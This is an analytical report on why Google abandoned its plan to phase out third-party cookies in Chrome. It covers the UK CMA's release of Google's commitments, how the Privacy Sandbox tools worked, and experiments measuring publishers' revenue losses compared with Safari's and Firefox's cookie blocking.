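The CMA stayed involved after Google proposed in July 2024 to ask users about third-party cookies instead of removing them. It regarded the prompt as another way to withdraw the cookies, since some people would choose to block them. It collected industry views over the summer and said in September that its competition concerns remained and the commitments would need updating. It was still negotiating new terms with Google in February 2025.

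On 11 April 2025 the CMA asked Google about its plans. Google replied on 16 April that it had no plans to introduce the prompt or make material changes to the cookie settings, and announced this publicly six days later. On 7 May Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. In June the CMA proposed to do so and gave the industry three weeks to respond.

The CMA received fifteen responses, all opposed to releasing the commitments. One ad tech firm said it understood that Google had rejected an attempt to agree new commitments, and warned that a release would look like capitulation. The CMA did not directly confirm or deny the claim, but replied that the talks had taken place while Google was planning the prompt, which Google had since dropped. The CMA released the commitments on 17 October 2025, and Google announced the same day that it was retiring most of the Privacy Sandbox tools.

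The vote of fifteen to none is less damning than it looks, because the respondents were ad tech firms, publishers, trade associations and other businesses with a stake in tracking, and they wanted protection against the removal of third-party cookies. In the CMA's account of their responses, nobody asked the CMA to make Google carry out its original plan. One publisher asked whether a future rule could forbid removing the cookies, and four respondents wanted Google to restore them for the 1% of users in the test.

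### The legal test

Under the Competition Act, the CMA may release commitments if the company asks, or if the CMA has reasonable grounds for believing that its competition concerns no longer arise. Under its own stricter guidance, the CMA will generally agree to a company's request only if those concerns have gone.

One association argued that the CMA had to be satisfied that none of its concerns "could still arise". The CMA rejected this, writing that "the applicable test is not whether similar concerns could ever arise again". In the example of the oak, the council would have to ask whether the landowner now plans to fell it, but not whether he might change his mind next year.

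This made Google's current intentions decisive, and the evidence for them came from Google. It had written that it had "no plans" to make material changes to the cookie settings, and no plans to steer more people towards Incognito mode, where Chrome blocks the cookies. Four respondents pointed out that Google's public statements did not cover the future. An ad tech firm accused the CMA of treating a description as a promise.

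The CMA answered that it was entitled to rely on Google's announcements and letters, as it had throughout the case, and that it could fine a company for giving it false or misleading information. But the threat of a fine only discourages Google from lying about its current plans. If Google truthfully says in April that it has no plans, making some in September does not make the April statement false. On 7 May, Google told the CMA that it "will not engage in material signal reduction" in ordinary browsing. Google attached an exit condition, because it could not rule out targeted changes in response to privacy problems, security problems or new legal duties.

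In 2022 the CMA refused to rely on Google's internal data policies because Google could reverse them on its own. In 2025 it relied on Google's statement of its intentions, which Google can also reverse on its own. The two positions can be reconciled. In 2022 Google had announced a plan, and the CMA had to consider what Google could do after carrying it out. By 2025 Google had dropped the plan, and the CMA explained that its concern had rested on that plan, not on Google's commercial incentives. This is a sound reading of the law, but it also means that a company can escape binding commitments by dropping a plan, even if its reasons for wanting the plan remain.

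### What the commitments achieved

The CMA says the commitments ensured that Google developed the Privacy Sandbox in consultation with the industry and without distorting competition in favour of its own ad services. The consultation is well documented. Google published regular reports on its progress and the feedback it received, and the CMA helped to shape the testing. It is much harder to know whether the commitments kept competition fair, because Google never removed the cookies and its rivals never had to depend on the new tools. The commitments had not guaranteed that the cookies would stay.

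An association argued that the CMA's reasoning was circular, since the new tools seemed too unimportant to harm competition only because the commitments had restrained Google. The CMA replied that the tools were unimportant because third-party cookies were still available and worked better. The CMA has the stronger case, because a tool that competitors can ignore gives its owner little power over them.

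The objectors were more persuasive when they asked the CMA to keep some protection in reserve. Two respondents suggested saving resources by cutting back technical reviews and quarterly reports. Seven wanted to keep the ban on discrimination in some form. The CMA gave these proposals the same general answer, that its concerns no longer arose and the burden of monitoring was no longer justified. But the waiting period requirement, which still had more than two years to run, would have been almost no burden to keep, since it required no work from anyone until Google decided to remove the cookies.

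The CMA may not have been free to keep only that part. The Act lets it accept new or altered commitments from the company but not write them itself, so Google would have had to offer a shorter version. Google had little reason to do so once it had asked for a full release. The CMA could have refused that request, because release is optional even when the legal test is met, but it would then have had to keep supervising a project that Google was closing down.

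If Google revives the plan, the CMA will have to start again. A publisher proposed thresholds that would bring the commitments back automatically, but the CMA said there was "no legal means" of setting them. The first investigation took thirteen months to produce binding terms. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now also allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements on companies it designates as having strategic market status. The CMA designated Google a week before it released the company from the commitments, but for search and search advertising, not Chrome.

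## How much money depended on the cookies, and did the replacements work?

In the best experiment so far, removing third-party cookies cut publishers' advertising revenue by about 29%, and Google's replacement tools recovered about 4% of that loss. Few companies were using the tools at the time, so the experiment is better evidence of the cookies' value than of the tools' potential.

### How the three main tools worked

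Each of the three main advertising tools moved a job from ad companies' servers into Chrome, which then shared less information than a cookie would have.

Topics replaced the record of a person's browsing with a few broad interests. *The Economics of PEAT*, the slides for a 2025 talk by the marketing economist Garrett Johnson, describes the procedure. Each week Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into 469 categories, such as Hockey or Cats, and left out sensitive subjects. It kept the person's top five categories and added one at random. An ad company could learn up to three categories, one for each of the last three weeks. If Maria spent the week on recipes, news and boots, the ad company on the newspaper's page might learn that she liked food, but not which sites she had visited.

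Grib and colleagues recount several studies showing that a company could collect a person's categories over time and use them to infer, with some probability, that visitors to two different sites were the same person. Topics also gave advertisers little information, because Chrome categorized a site by its domain name alone. An article about tennis on a general news site counted as news.

Protected Audience handled ads that follow up on a visit to a shop, like the one for Maria's boots. The shop's page had Chrome add her to an interest group for people who had looked at boots, and Chrome stored that membership on her device. When she opened the newspaper, Chrome ran an auction on the device among the groups she belonged to and showed the winning ad. Ad companies received only limited reports of the result, and no server held a list of what she had looked at.

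Several research teams found hidden channels that still let a company extract information about a user from these auctions or build a stable identifier. Google had also planned to show the winning ad in a sealed frame, called a Fenced Frame, to stop the newspaper from learning which ad had won, but Grib and colleagues never saw a site use one.

Attribution Reporting told advertisers whether their ads had led to sales. Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, explain that Chrome recorded ad clicks and purchases, matched them itself, and sent either coarse reports on single events or summaries covering many people. It delayed the reports and added random noise so that nobody could trace a sale to a particular person.

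The noise hurt small advertisers most. If it typically shifts a count by about ten, a retailer with 2,000 sales would hardly notice, but the boot shop, with 12, might see 2 or 22. The amount of noise depends on a setting called epsilon. Under differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy, any report may be at most e^ε times as likely with Maria's data as without it. At an epsilon of 1, that factor is about 2.7, and a report reveals little about her. At 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Grib and colleagues cite a formal proof that Attribution Reporting met this definition, so its privacy protection held up better than that of the other two tools. But ad companies generally told the CMA they would need the highest epsilon, and so the weakest protection, for acceptable results.

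Companies that wanted to use the tools also had to register and certify that they would not use them to re-identify people. Beugin and colleagues criticise this as a promise whose enforcement and legal consequences are unclear.

### Why the early estimates disagreed

The 52% loss that Schuh cited in 2019 came from *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019), which reports an experiment by two Google employees. For 96 days, they switched off personalised ads for a small, randomly chosen share of users on sites that sold ads automatically through Google Ad Manager. Revenue from those users fell by an average of 52% across the 500 largest publishers, and by 64% for the median publisher. News publishers' revenue from those users fell by 62% on average.

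The same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti estimated a loss of about 4%, according to Ravichandran and Korula. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) reports the Marotta estimate as an 8% fall in ad prices. A publisher earning $100 would keep $48 under Google's figure and $96 under the 4% figure. If the lower loss is right, publishers had little reason to resist the removal of the cookies.

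Marotta and colleagues analysed the records of a single publisher and did not control which visitors had cookies, whereas Google assigned users at random and studied far more publishers. Random assignment matters because visitors without cookies may otherwise differ from other visitors in ways that advertisers care about. If people who delete their cookies tend to be richer, for example, advertisers may pay more to reach them for that reason, which would hide part of what the cookies are worth. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they know about them and have the data.

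The 52% may overstate the long-run loss. Only a random group of users lost cookies, so advertisers who could not recognise them could spend their money on everyone else. If nobody had cookies, advertisers could not do this, and some of the money would probably return to the same sites. Ravichandran and Korula point to effects that could make the loss larger, such as advertisers moving their budgets away from these sites altogether. Google also had an interest in a large estimate, since it was arguing at the time against browsers that blocked cookies outright.

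Most other estimates fell between these two, including Laub and colleagues' 18% and a 2013 prediction by Johnson of 38.5%. By the time Google was ready to test its own tools, there was fairly wide agreement that publishers would lose money, but not on how much.

### The 2024 experiment

Google and the CMA designed an experiment that outside companies could join. From January 2024, Chrome placed randomly chosen browsers in three groups.

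| Group | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools | Share of Chrome traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Yes | Not used for choosing ads | 1% |
| Tools only | No | Yes | 0.75% |
| Neither | No | No | 0.25% |

Comparing the status quo with the group that had neither cookies nor tools shows what the cookies were worth, and comparing the two groups without cookies shows how much the tools helped. Google labelled a further 7.5% of traffic on which the cookies still worked but testers were supposed to ignore them. The CMA gave results from this traffic less weight because companies outside the test could still use the cookies to bid against the testers.

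*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) is the most complete independent analysis of publishers' revenue. The Boston University researchers used data from Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, many of them about food, home and family. The data covered more than 200 million ad impressions (showings of an ad) on more than 5,000 publishers' sites. Removing the cookies cut revenue by 29.1%, and the replacement tools recovered 4.2% of that loss.

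A publisher that earned $100 with third-party cookies would earn $70.90 without them. The tools would recover 4.2% of the $29.10 loss, or about $1.20, bringing the publisher to roughly $72.10.

Reports of this study give two different figures for the loss. Stronach explains in *Study: Google's Sandbox won't save publisher profits* that the 29.1% covers all impressions, while the loss was 35.3% on those that had carried a third-party cookie. Some people in the status quo group had no such cookies, so removing them did not change the price of their ads, which lowered the average loss. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* uses the higher figure and gives a loss of about 66% in the European Union.

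Slow loading explains part of why the tools recovered so little. Protected Audience auctions took longer, and if an ad takes too long to load, the publisher earns nothing. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Johnson set out in his slides, a publisher's $100 fell to $71.76 without cookies and to $74.86 with the tools, counting only ads that had loaded. On those figures the tools recovered 11% of the loss. But the group with the tools also had 3.1% fewer impressions than expected. Counting the missing ads as zero gives

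74.86 × 0.969 = 72.54

and the share of the loss that the tools recovered falls to

(72.54 − 71.76) ÷ (100 − 71.76) = 2.8%.

Anyone who measured revenue only on ads that appeared would have made the tools look about four times as effective.

The study covers only one ad management company, Raptive, whose sites are not typical of newspapers, and the Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the study. But Raptive had data on what its publishers earned from every buyer, whereas a single ad exchange has data only on its own sales.

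The news site in the first section earned 60% of its income from these ads. If all its readers used Chrome, a 29% loss of that ad revenue would reduce its total income by about 17%. The tools would shrink that loss by less than one percentage point.

### What other testers found

The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) compiles reports from Google and 24 other businesses. Ten testers other than Google supplied comparable figures for publishers' revenue per impression when the tools replaced the cookies. All ten found losses, from about 20% to about 50%, with a median of 30%. Gu and colleagues' study was one of the ten, so the two results are not fully independent.

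Google's own tests had better results. Google (2024) reported that publishers using Ad Manager lost 34% of their automated ad revenue without cookies or the replacement tools, but only 20% with the tools. For AdSense, which serves mostly smaller sites, the losses were 21% and 18%. MediaPost's *33% decline in CPMs seen in Sandbox-enabled impressions* reports less encouraging results from the ad exchange Index Exchange, and Digiday reports a much larger loss in a test by Criteo, which specialises in showing ads to people who have visited online shops.

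| Who ran the test | What it measured | Change without cookies or tools | Change with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, with Raptive | Publisher revenue | −29.1% | −27.9% |
| Google, Ad Manager | Automated publisher revenue | −34% | −20% |
| Google, AdSense | Automated publisher revenue | −21% | −18% |
| Index Exchange | Ad prices | −36% | −33% |
| Ten testers, in the CMA's summary | Revenue per impression | Not summarised | −30% (median) |
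| Criteo | Publisher revenue | Not given | −60% |

Google's Ad Manager result may stand out because Google gained business from its rivals during the test. Ad Manager sold about 9% more impressions in the group with the tools than in the status quo group. Few other exchanges were ready to run Protected Audience auctions, so some sales probably moved to Google. A publisher that sold the same ad space through Google instead of a competitor would appear in Google's data to have recovered revenue, even if its total income had not changed. The CMA put little weight on this shift by itself, because Google had tested before most other companies were taking part.

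Like many other testers, Google also excluded traffic that was not yet ready for the tools from its headline results. But Google's early start probably made its tools look worse, since it had few other bidders to compete with.

Publishers' loss without any tools shrank from 52% in Google's 2019 study to 34% in the 2024 test, so most of the improvement that Google presented as significant progress did not come from the tools. The 2019 study had switched off personalised ads altogether, while publishers in the 2024 test could still use first-party data and identifiers.

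### Two meanings of "recovery"

Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024), a summary for advertisers, reported an "89% recovery" in spending on Google Display Ads, meaning that spending reached 89% of its level with cookies. Gu and colleagues' 4.2% is the share of the lost money that came back, so the two figures can't be compared directly. By Google's definition, Gu and colleagues' publishers would have had a 72% recovery, and about 71% with no tools.

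The same summary reported that conversions per dollar (sales or other results for each dollar spent) reached 95% of their previous level on Display & Video 360, Google's buying platform for larger advertisers. That figure covers only campaigns designed to maximise conversions. The CMA reports a 32% fall across all campaigns on the platform. Spending there on campaigns aimed only at previous visitors, which depend most on cookies, reached 49% of its earlier level.

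Advertisers lost a much smaller share of their sales than of their clicks, apparently because most customers bought anyway. Johnson's slides describe a study of more than 2,000 advertisers that show ads to people who have visited their online shops. Clicks on these ads fell by 88% without cookies and by 47% with the replacement tools. The advertisers' conversions from all sources, including sales, fell by 4.4% without cookies and by 3.6% with the tools, a difference too uncertain to prove that the tools helped.

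### What Google stood to lose on its own sites

Google uses third-party cookies to check whether ads on Search and YouTube lead to sales on other companies' sites. In its test of Attribution Reporting, 15% of search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns had measurement errors above 20%. On two of Google's tools for buying ads elsewhere on the web, more than two thirds of campaigns that counted sales after a click had errors that large.

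The CMA reports that poorer measurement would have reduced Google's revenue by up to 10% on Search and by 10% to 20% on YouTube. At 2025 revenue, the YouTube loss would be $4 billion to $8 billion, or 1% to 2% of Alphabet's total. This estimate is rough because the test covered only Chrome users and certain types of automated campaign. Still, it suggests that Google's own revenue depended on the cookies more than the shrinking Google Network figures imply. Google published the test on 28 March 2025, less than four weeks before it dropped the plan for a user prompt, but the timing alone does not show that the test led to that decision.

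### How many companies used the tools

Adoption of the replacements was modest even at its height. In *The advent of privacy-centric digital advertising*, Johnson and Neumann (2024) tracked almost 60,000 leading commercial websites around the time of the experiment and found that adoption varied by tool. Beugin and colleagues studied the 100,000 most popular sites over seven years and found that use of most of the tools had levelled off by the third quarter of 2024, when Google gave up its plan to remove the cookies.

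Grib and colleagues recorded the decline by visiting the top 10,000 sites weekly from June 2025 to January 2026. By the end, Attribution Reporting appeared on about 21% of sites and Topics on about 17%. Protected Audience had fallen from about 8% to under 1%, mostly before Google announced that it was retiring the tools. These percentages cover only the sites where the researchers' software accepted the cookie banner, fewer than half of those it loaded.

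Ordinary third-party cookies remained far more common than any of these tools. The paper reports them on 75% of sites, but on about 70% in its direct comparison with CHIPS, the cookies kept separate for each site. Google's advertising domain, DoubleClick, set ordinary cookies on about 55% of sites and CHIPS on about 12%. Of 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week of the study, and 41 in the last.

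This decline came after Google had decided to keep the cookies, so it cannot show how many companies would have used the tools if Google had removed them. Studies during the testing period had found Topics on 30% to 40% of sites.

### Why low adoption distorts the experiment

A tool that depends on many companies will perform badly in a test if most of them don't take part. Suppose the newspaper auctions its ad space to three buying firms, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The firms would bid $6, $5 and $2 with information about Maria, but $2 each without it.

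| Firms using the tool | Bids | Newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2, $2, $2 | $2 |
| Only the highest bidder | $6, $2, $2 | $2 |
| The two highest bidders | $6, $5, $2 | $5 |

The tool works perfectly in every row, yet the newspaper gains nothing until a second firm adopts it. Real auctions are messier, but the example shows that low adoption, as well as a weak tool, can lead to a small recovery. In AdExchanger's *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies*, Johnson says that if nobody uses the tools, "the effect will be zero relative to the cookieless baseline". He expected more advertisers to adopt them if the cookies were removed.

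His advertiser study gives some support to that view. When advertisers bought through the tools, they got 82% to 93% as many clicks or sales per dollar or impression as they did with cookies, but they could buy fewer ads. People in the trade made the same point during the testing. Marketing Brew's *Google's Privacy Sandbox isn't ready for prime time* (2024) quotes one who said the numbers did not "really reflect a future reality" because cookies were still abundant.

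The CMA gave other reasons why a full removal might have hurt less than the test suggested. Advertisers could no longer have moved their budgets to users with cookies, and companies would have had time to improve their systems and find other ways to recognise people. One publisher that used alternative identifiers reduced its loss by a median of 9 percentage points across regions.

However, some problems made the measured loss too small. Some sellers put identifiers back into bid requests after Chrome had removed the cookies, and buyers' pricing software was trained on years of cookie data that would eventually have gone out of date. The CMA concluded that there was "material uncertainty" about how closely the results would match the effects of a full removal.

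Wider adoption would not have fixed every weakness. Two exchanges or similar firms found that Topics raised revenue per impression by only about 4% over choosing ads by page content, and three buying firms found that it added little to their other methods. The CMA also warned that Protected Audience's delays could get worse as more companies joined, unless Google and the industry invested in making the auctions faster.

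## Why did Google give up when Safari and Firefox had already blocked the same cookies?

Apple and Mozilla blocked third-party cookies at little cost to themselves because neither ran ad tech for websites across the open web or had promised to wait until advertisers had a substitute. Google ran such ad tech, had made that promise, and had given a regulator the power to delay the change. These differences explain Google's retreat better than a simple wish to protect its income, although it probably had some income to protect.

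### How the two browsers blocked the cookies

Since its launch in 2003, Apple's Safari has refused third-party cookies from any domain the user had not visited directly, according to *COOKIEGRAPH* (2022), a study of newer tracking methods. That stopped little-known ad companies but not Facebook, which most people had visited. In September 2017 Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which used machine learning to detect domains that followed people across sites and then restricted them. Apple tightened it over several updates as ad companies found ways around it, and on 24 March 2020 Safari began to block all third-party cookies by default.

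By then this was a small step for Safari. *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, a post from the team that builds Safari's engine, WebKit, told developers that the browser was already blocking most of these cookies. A service that needed one, such as an embedded sign-in box, could ask for the user's permission through a tool Apple had released two years earlier. The post also said Chrome's makers had announced "they'll be shipping it by 2022", so even a competitor's engineers had read Google's conditional plan as a promise.

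Firefox moved more slowly. Mozilla experimented with blocking in 2013 but did not make it the default. It turned on protection for new users in June 2019 and for everyone on 3 September, according to Mozilla's *Today's Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default* and *Firefox Release Notes* (2019). This protection blocked only the cookies of companies on a list of known trackers. In June 2022, Mozilla gave all users a stronger protection that keeps a separate set of cookies for each site, according to MacRumors' *Firefox's Total Cookie Protection Now Available to All Users by Default* (2022). An ad company can still store a number in Maria's browser when she opens the recipe site, but it gets a different number when she opens the newspaper.

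Mozilla took about six years to go from its first experiment to blocking by default, roughly as long as Google's whole attempt. But Apple and Mozilla both worked in steps, and each step reduced tracking as soon as it shipped. Google left nearly all of the reduction to a single future date, so every delay postponed that reduction.

### What the blocking cost publishers

According to the ad industry, Safari's blocking hurt publishers badly. *Apple's Safari privacy features are driving down prices for advertisers*, from 9to5Mac, cites data from Rubicon Project, a firm that sells ad space for publishers. In that data, the price of reaching Safari users fell by more than 60% in two years, while Chrome prices rose slightly. About 9% of Safari users on iPhones let outside companies track them, compared with 79% of mobile Chrome users. Criteo said Safari's blocking cost it $25 million in the last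 quarter of 2017, or 9% of its revenue after paying for ad space.

The largest academic study, *Taking the biscuit* (Duckworth, Myśliwski and Nesheim, 2023), found a much smaller effect. It followed more than a thousand advertisers from 2017 to 2020 and compared what the same campaigns paid on Safari and on Chrome before and after each of Apple's updates in each country, nearly 150 launches in all. In open auctions, where the effect was larger than in other types of sale, Apple's changes made Safari ads only 5% cheaper relative to Chrome. In those four years, the price gap between the two browsers never came near the 50% to 60% that people in the trade reported.

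One possible reason is that the study measured what advertisers paid, and publishers may have received less because the firms in between kept more. That can't be the only reason. In the earlier example, the boot shop paid $5.00 for a thousand showings and the newspaper received $3.50. If the shop's price fell by 5% to $4.75 and the newspaper's income fell by 60% to $1.40, the firms in between would have to keep $3.35 instead of $1.50. Duckworth and colleagues also suggest that buyers may have used the lower prices to move to better sites, so the average price fell less than the price of any given space. The CMA had evidence from three publishers who earned substantially less per page on Safari and Firefox than on other browsers, so publishers probably lost well over 5%, though it is unclear how much more.

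Whatever its size, the loss came with a cushion, because advertisers who wanted to follow people could still do so on Chrome. The CMA compiled these shares of page views:

| Share of page views, 2021 | UK | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | 33.7% | 18.9% |
| Firefox | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Chrome | 49.0% | 64.5% |

Blocking in Safari and Firefox affected about 37% of UK page views and 23% worldwide. Adding Chrome would have raised both figures to more than 85%. Google would have ended cross-site cookies for the web as a whole, and publishers and ad tech firms would have directed their complaints at Google.

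### Both rivals live partly on Google's money

Apple earns its money mainly from devices and services, and markets privacy as one of their features. An independent consultant told Digiday after the 2017 change that "Apple doesn't rely on an ad business."

Mozilla's finances look more awkward. Its finance chief testified in May 2025 that it earned $570 million the year before, and Nerdschalk's *85% of Mozilla's Revenue at Risk!* reports that about 85% of that came from Google. Another account of the testimony, *Firefox could be doomed without Google search deal, says executive*, can be read as saying that Google provides 85% of Firefox's revenue, which is 90% of Mozilla's total. That would make Google's share about 77%. Either way, Google paid Mozilla more than $400 million, mostly for being Firefox's default search engine. It pays Apple far more for the same position in Safari, an estimated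 $20 billion in 2022 according to the judge in the US search case.

Apple and Mozilla could block cross-site tracking without endangering the payments they receive from Google. Google pays them a share of the revenue from ads that people see when they search from Safari or Firefox, and those ads hardly need cookies, because Google can choose them based on what the person has just typed. Advertising helps pay for all three browsers, but only Google also earned money from ads that depended on cross-site cookies.

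Keeping a privacy promise cost Apple and Mozilla almost nothing and gave their reputations a worthwhile boost. Their example shows that a browser can work without third-party cookies, but it is weak evidence of whether a company will give up something its customers pay for.

### Apple's tracking prompt and the fines it drew

In April 2021, Apple extended its approach from websites to apps. App Tracking Transparency, introduced with iOS 14.5, requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Until then, apps could track anyone who had not opted out.

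*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, which used data on billions of ad showings in 19 countries, found that the trackable share of Apple traffic in the United States fell from 73% to 18% after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. Advertisers paid 51% more for a trackable showing than for an untrackable one. If an untrackable showing cost $1, the value of a hundred showings fell from about $137 to $109, or about 20%, which is close to the paper's estimate of 21%. Nieman Lab's *Browser cookies, as unkillable as cockroaches, won't be leaving Google Chrome* (2024) mentions reports that the prompt cost social media platforms nearly $10 billion.

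Competition authorities objected to this too. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million, and in December 2025 the Italian authority fined it about €98.6 million. Both accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim but found Apple's method disproportionate. Apple, like Google, controlled a platform that other companies needed, and it sold ads of its own.

Apple and Google faced their regulators at different stages, though. In March 2021 the French authority declined to block Apple's prompt before its launch, so Apple went ahead and paid a fine four years later. The fine was worth a few hours of Apple's sales, an amount a rich company can absorb. Google had accepted a waiting period, so its regulator could step in before the change and stop it altogether.

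### Would Google have gained from removing the cookies?

The CMA expected the removal to help Google against its rivals. If display ads on the open web became less effective, some advertisers would move their money to search ads, where Google had little competition. For the rest, Google could still recognise people when other sellers could not. The CMA quoted 2020 marketing material in which Google warned advertisers that cookie restrictions made it harder to limit repeated ads and measure results, then recommended its own measurement products. 9to5Mac reported that Safari's earlier blocking had similarly been good news for Facebook, Google and Amazon.

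Google correctly told the CMA that its own targeting and measurement on other companies' sites would stop working without third-party cookies, but most of its advertising revenue comes from its own sites.

A company can gain market share and lose money at the same time, which partly explains why Google abandoned a plan that its regulator thought would strengthen it. In an invented example, advertisers spend $100 on Google's sites and $40 on rival sites. Removing the cookies makes Google's ads harder to measure, which costs it $8. If Google can use its own data freely, rivals lose $12, and half of that moves to Google. If binding commitments limit how Google uses its data, rivals lose $8, and a quarter of that moves to Google.

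| | Google's sites | Rival sites | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies stay | $100 | $40 | 71% |
| Removal, Google uses its data freely | $98 | $28 | 78% |
| Removal, commitments limit its data | $94 | $32 | 75% |

Google's share rises in both cases, which is what worried the CMA, but its income falls in both, and falls further under the commitments. If all $12 that rivals lost in the second row had moved to Google, it would have earned $104, more than before removal. Nobody has measured how much money would have moved, so we don't know whether removal would have helped or hurt Google overall. The commitments probably made removal less attractive, because they restricted the advantages and left Google with the costs.

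### Was Google protecting its own revenue?

If Google retreated to protect its income, we would expect it to have had substantial revenue at stake and to have lost enthusiasm for the phase-out as it learned how much.

The figures the CMA reported for poorer ad measurement imply that Google could have lost up to about $22 billion on Search at 2025 revenue, or more than 5% of Alphabet's total. That is the top of a rough range, but it is far more than Google could have lost on other publishers' sites. The contrast with Apple and Mozilla also suggests that advertising revenue mattered, since Google is the only one of the three browser makers with a large advertising business and the only one that kept the cookies.

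The timing fits the revenue explanation less well. Google announced the removal a few months after its experiment found that publishers lost half their revenue without cookies, and it kept the plan for four and a half years. It published the measurement results in March 2025, eight months after it abandoned full removal, although its staff may have known of similar results earlier. Google could also expect advertisers who left the open web to move some of their spending to Search and YouTube. Nor does the revenue explanation account for the user prompt, which Google proposed in July 2024 and discussed for nine more months even though it would have deprived Google of some of the same measurement data.

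Lost revenue is therefore a plausible reason why Google lacked determination, but it only weakly explains why Google gave up when it did.

### Did the CMA stop it?

If the CMA was the main obstacle, Google's delays should coincide with the regulator's actions, and Google should have backed away from anything the regulator was still contesting.

Much of this happened. The CMA published its first proposal to accept commitments on 11 June 2021, and Google announced its first delay 13 days later. In December 2023, the only condition Google still named for the phase-out was resolving the CMA's concerns. Google delayed a third time in April 2024 because the CMA needed time to review test results. Proposing a prompt didn't free Google from its commitments, since the CMA still had concerns and Google faced new negotiations over a weaker measure. Dropping the prompt ended those negotiations and gave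 Google grounds to ask for release from the commitments.

The campaign group whose complaint helped start the case claims credit. Its co-founder, James Rosewell, told MediaPost that the outcome was "a victory for the Open Web", though he would probably say so whatever the real cause.

The CMA never told Google to keep the cookies, and Google never gave the notice that would have started the waiting period. The two later delays also had causes besides the CMA. In July 2022 Google said companies wanted more time to test, which was probably true because the tools were still changing.

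The contrast with the other browsers favours the regulatory explanation. Mozilla had about 3% of UK page views and no ad exchange, so competition authorities had little reason to worry about Firefox. Google needed its regulator not to object because it owned both the leading browser and a large share of the ad tech. Even so, the CMA's oversight mattered mainly because the replacement tools did not work well enough to satisfy it. With good tools, Google would have had a reasonable chance of getting through the waiting period.

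### Were the tools simply too weak?

If Google gave up because its replacement tools were poor, we would expect it to have backed out as the test results came in, and the companies that tested the tools to have been disappointed.

On 22 July 2024, the day Google announced its new approach, it also released test results showing substantial losses for publishers even with its replacement tools. Several ad tech firms had published worse results in the preceding weeks. The Boston University team wrote in its published paper, as quoted by the university, that its findings and others "informed Google's decision to abandon its plan". The team worked with the test data and not inside Google, so this is an informed inference rather than testimony.

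Google's target is unknown. Criteo claimed that Google meant to limit publishers' losses to 5%, but Victor Wong, a senior director at Google, replied that this "has never been a goal", as Marketing Brew reported. If 5% was the target, the tools fell far short of it. Without a target, Google could not have known when the tools were good enough, and the January 2020 conditions had this flaw from the start.

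Weak replacement tools alone don't explain why Google gave up, because Apple and Mozilla blocked the same cookies without any comparable set of advertising tools. Weak tools could stop Google only because it needed to satisfy publishers and advertisers. It sold them services, it had promised to meet their needs, and the CMA was listening to their complaints.

Garrett Johnson, one of the Boston University researchers, told AdExchanger's *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?* that he thinks Google began in good faith to build "a thoughtful replacement", though some people suspect it never meant to finish the phase-out and built the tools for show. Google also switched off the cookies for 30 million people, which would have been an expensive step if it was only pretending.

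### The deadline nobody believed

The tools' usefulness also depended on how many companies used them, and companies had little reason to invest in tools for a change they did not expect. In slides, Johnson calls this a "chicken & egg" problem. A two-player example shows how it can cause an otherwise workable plan to fail.

The players are Google and the firm that buys ads for the boot shop. The firm earns $50 million a year with cookies, and preparing for the new tools costs it $10 million. If Google removes the cookies, the firm earns $40 million before that cost if it has prepared and $15 million if it has not. Google gains $20 million in goodwill if it removes the cookies when the firm is ready, but loses $30 million in business and complaints if the firm isn't. Keeping the cookies costs Google $10 million in damaged relations if the firm has already spent money on preparing, and nothing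 if the firm has waited.

| Gains in $ million | Google removes the cookies | Google keeps the cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prepares | Firm 30, Google 20 | Firm 40, Google −10 |
| Firm waits | Firm 15, Google −30 | Firm 50, Google 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither the firm nor Google would do better by changing course alone. In one, the firm prepares and Google removes the cookies. In the other, the firm waits and Google keeps them.

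Which one they reach depends on the firm's belief. Let p be the probability, in the firm's opinion, that Google will go through with it. The firm expects

30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 10p

if it prepares, and

15p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 35p

if it waits. Preparing is better when 25p is more than 10, so when p is above 40%. At 80%, the firm expects $32 million from preparing and $22 million from waiting, so it prepares. After two or three delays it might put the probability at 30%. Preparing is then worth $37 million and waiting $39.5 million, so it waits. Google can see that the firm is not ready and prefers to keep the cookies, which proves the firm right. The tool is exactly as good as before, and nobody has lied.

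The firm also earns most if it waits and the cookies stay. An industry in that position has reason to hope for delay and to insist that it isn't ready, even if it could be.

A credible date would have solved the problem, because if the firm were certain of removal, it would compare $30 million with $15 million and prepare at once. Marketing Brew reported that the ad tech firm NextRoll asked Google for a final date so that companies could plan, and that Criteo asked it to remove the cookies in waves. Google's spokesman said that a true marketplace for the tools would not exist "until adoption expands alongside third-party cookieless traffic", which describes the trap well. But Google could not offer a certain date after February 2022, because the CMA might object during the waiting period. Apple had blocked the cookies first and let ad companies adapt, so they had no promise to doubt.

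There is reasonable evidence that doubts about Google's plan held back adoption of its replacement tools. Most consumer marketers in Forrester's 2024 survey did not expect Google to remove the cookies. A publishing executive told Digiday that "we can't over-index on the amount of resourcing" their company put into the tools. Johnson found that use of Topics dipped after the July 2024 reversal. AdExchanger reports that the tools recovered about 22% of lost revenue in Europe instead of 4%, and that 43% of European users in the Raptive experiment had opted out of cookie tracking, against 19% in the United States. Johnson thinks companies in Europe had more reason to adopt the tools because cookies already reached fewer people there.

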